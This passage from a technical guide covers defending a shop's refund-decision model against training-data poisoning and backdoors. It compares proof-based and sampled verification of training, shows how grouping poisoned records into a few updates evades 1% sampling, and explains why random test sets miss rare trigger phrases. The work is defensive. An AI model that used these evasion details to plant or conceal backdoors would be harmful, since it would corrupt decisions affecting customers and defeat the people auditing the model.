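The refund endpoint can refuse any version of the rules lower than the last one it accepted. That would be too strict for training data, because the shop may need to retrain on an old version to find when a fault began. Instead, whoever starts a training run should name the exact Merkle root, and the program should compare it with a signed list of withdrawn versions. The list needs an expiry date, or the intruder could replay an old copy of it too. Withdrawing old versions also keeps erased customers' claims from returning to the training data through a forgotten backup.

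A check also does not prevent an attack if nothing depends on its result. In the TanStack attack, both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because a test step found a problem, but the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish them. SLSA says an alert on packages published from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

At the shop, the release program should therefore refuse any model that lacks a signed record of a passed dataset check. It must also treat a missing signature as a failure, because otherwise an intruder who can't forge a signature could get past the check by deleting it.

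### Linking a dataset to a model

A genuine signature on a correct dataset doesn't show that a model was trained on that dataset. Someone could train the model on different records and store it next to the approved dataset. This risk matters most when a vendor trains the model, because the shop can watch its own training machine.

Of the ways to link a model to its training data, a signed training record takes the least computation, little more than hashing the files. The training program signs a statement that contains the hashes of the dataset, the starting model, the code and the finished model. This works for a model of any size. But a dishonest vendor can sign a false statement, and so can an intruder who controls the training machine.

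Trusted hardware makes it harder for a vendor to lie. The processor runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement about which code ran there. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) argues that such hardware alone can't prove which data a vendor used. That is true of the paper's own optional set-up, in which the program that selects the records runs inside the protected area but the training normally runs outside it. Hashing the dataset and doing all the training inside would provide stronger evidence. The shop would still have to trust the chip's maker, and *ZKPROV* warns of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from things like timing or power use.

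Other systems use mathematics to replace some of this trust. Akgül's team proves that every training update was computed correctly, while *ZKPROV* proves relations between a signed dataset description and the finished model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reruns a random sample of the updates.

| System | What it checks | Measured cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Every update follows the declared method and uses records from the committed dataset | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update to prove; under 0.2 seconds for the final check | Small adapters (ranks 8 and 16) on a frozen model |
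| *ZKPROV* | An authority signed the dataset's description, and the provider's figures about the model are consistent | 0.84 to 1.45 seconds to prove; 0.43 to 1.06 seconds to check | An adapted 8-billion-parameter model |
| Liu and Sharma | A random 1% of updates match the recorded data | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 100 million to 2 billion parameters |

#### Proving every update

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. In Akgül and colleagues' method, the trainer first publishes the dataset's Merkle root and the hashes of the starting model and the training settings. For each parameter update, the trainer proves that the records came from the committed dataset and that the new parameters follow from the old ones. The trainer then combines the proofs into a single proof of about 4 to 6 MB.

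The computation needed for the proof grows with the number of trained parameters. The method therefore leaves the original model unchanged and trains only adapters, small matrices added to its layers. It also replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove. These approximations increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

One pass through the shop's million claims, in batches of 64, takes 15,625 updates. At the measured speeds, proving them one after another would take between 3 and 5.6 days. A vendor that retrains every few months could probably accept that, especially since several machines can share the work.

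#### Proving relations after training

*ZKPROV* is faster because it skips proving the training steps. An authority signs a description of the dataset, including the root of a hash tree over its records. With each answer, the provider proves that this signature is valid and that it has correctly computed certain figures from the change in the model's weights.

The paper reports exactly the same timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, so at least one of the two series may be wrong.

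The larger problem is that nothing in these checks connects the change in the weights to the dataset. Let W₀ be the original weights, W the weights after training, and v a list of numbers derived from the provider's commitments to the signed description. The provider proves that

D = W − W₀

B = D · v

A dishonest provider can train on other records, obtain different weights, and compute D and B from those, and both equations will still hold. The paper's formal definition of a forgery covers only descriptions that the authority never signed, so its soundness proof doesn't rule this out. The method shows that the provider holds a properly signed description, but the paper's claim that the model must have learned from that dataset doesn't follow.

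#### Repeating a sample of updates

In Liu and Sharma's system, a program records a hash of the data for each update and fingerprints of the model before and after it. After it has recorded these, a random draw determines whether to repeat the update from the recorded data and compare the results. A dishonest trainer therefore can't know in advance which updates he can safely falsify. An auditor with access to the training data can also check that the run left out a given record, such as a claim that the shop has erased.

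Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning, but their attacks spread the undeclared data evenly through the training run. If a trainer falsifies k updates and the system repeats 1% of all updates, the chance that it repeats none of the false ones is 0.99^k. An attacker can keep k small by grouping the poisoned records in a few updates.

| Poisoned records | Records per false update | False updates | Chance of missing them all |
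|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 8% |
| 250 | Up to 64 | 4 | 96% |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 99% |

Poisoned records may work less well when the model trains on them all at once, so the last two rows don't show that such an attack would succeed. But to catch a single false update with 95% probability, the system would have to repeat 95% of the updates, which is close to training the model twice.

The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or copy that program's behaviour, even though he controls the training script, data and memory. A zero-knowledge version would avoid this assumption but run more slowly.

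These methods also work as designed when the dataset itself is bad. If the signed dataset includes the bribed labeller's 32 claims, even a valid proof shows only that the model was trained on them.

### Checking the records before training

The shop therefore has to check the content as well as the signature. It can start by limiting how many records each source can contribute. If it accepts at most five claims per customer, an attacker needs seven accounts to supply 32 records and 50 accounts to supply 250.

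These limits should be absolute numbers wherever possible, because the number of poisoned records often matters more than their share. A supplier limited to 1% of a million records can still deliver 10,000, far more than most of the poisoning attacks described earlier needed. If a strict absolute limit would make a supplier useless, the shop has to inspect that supplier's records more closely.

Akgül and colleagues can also prove that a training run respected such limits. Their proofs cover quotas for categories of records, so an auditor can confirm that a vendor stayed below a limit without seeing the records.

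To check labels, the shop can run its current model on the new records and list those where the model gave the recorded label a very low probability. If the list has 3,000 claims, a second person can relabel them in 250 hours, for $7,500. This would find many claims that a bribed labeller approved. It would miss clean-label poisoning and any injected phrase that already fools the current model, because the model would give the wrongful approval a high probability.

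Simple counts help too. Comparing the number of trucks with the number in the previous version of the dataset would have exposed Dahme's label attack, which removed about a quarter of them. The shop could make the same comparison for each product type, labeller and supplier.

An outlier check flags records that are unlike the others with the same label. Poisoned records that share a phrase may form an unusually tight group, so the check should flag tight groups as well as isolated records. A person should review the flagged records, because claims written in a rare language also look unusual. If the shop deleted those claims automatically, the model would get worse at judging those customers' refunds.

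### Testing the retrained model

After training, the shop can run the old and new models on the same claims and look at those where the resulting action changed. Suppose the action changes for 150 of 10,000 claims, and 60 of those involve glassware. If glassware makes up 1% of all claims, the action has changed for 60 of the 100 glassware claims. Someone who checks only a single accuracy figure could easily miss this.

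The comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share. If a supplier's bad records were already in last year's dataset, the old and new models may make the same mistakes. The shop can check for this by training another model without that supplier's records and comparing it with the one trained on all the records.

The shop also needs test claims that never enter the training data. If the retraining pipeline creates the test set by splitting its collected records, a dishonest labeller's decisions end up in both sets, and the model scores well for repeating them. A better test set consists of claims that two trusted employees have labelled independently. The shop should sign this set with a key that the retraining pipeline can't use.

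### Why a random test misses a rare trigger

Held-out tests are much weaker against a backdoor. Suppose its trigger is a phrase that appears in 1 of every 10,000 requests. The chance that a random test of 10,000 cases contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. A larger test is more likely to include the trigger, but someone has to establish the right answer for every case. The last column assumes five minutes per case at $30 an hour.

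| Test cases | Chance that none contains the trigger | Expected cases with the trigger | Cost of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 | $2,500 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 | $25,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 3 | $75,000 |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% | 10 | $250,000 |

A test can include the trigger and still fail to reveal the backdoor. If the model is wrong on 5% of ordinary claims, a test of 10,000 claims produces about 500 errors, and the trigger adds about one more. A test of 100,000 produces about 5,000 errors, and the trigger adds about ten. Nobody would notice those ten unless they already suspected the trigger phrase.

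A frequency of 1 in 10,000 is also an optimistic assumption for testing. An attacker can choose a phrase that no honest customer would write and put it only in his own claims. A test set of honest claims, however large, will then never contain it.

The shop has a better chance if it builds the test from suspicious phrases. A program can list phrases that occur unusually often with one label in the training data, insert each into ordinary claims, and check whether the model's answer changes. Trying 1,000 phrases in 100 claims each takes 100,000 decisions but no new labelling, because the program compares the model's answer on each altered claim with its answer on the original. Some changes will be legitimate, because a phrase such as "arrived in pieces" is real evidence. A person therefore still has to review the phrases with the largest effect.

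This test finds only triggers that appear as recognisable phrases in the training records, so it would miss Huang and colleagues' attack unless the shop guessed the right subject.
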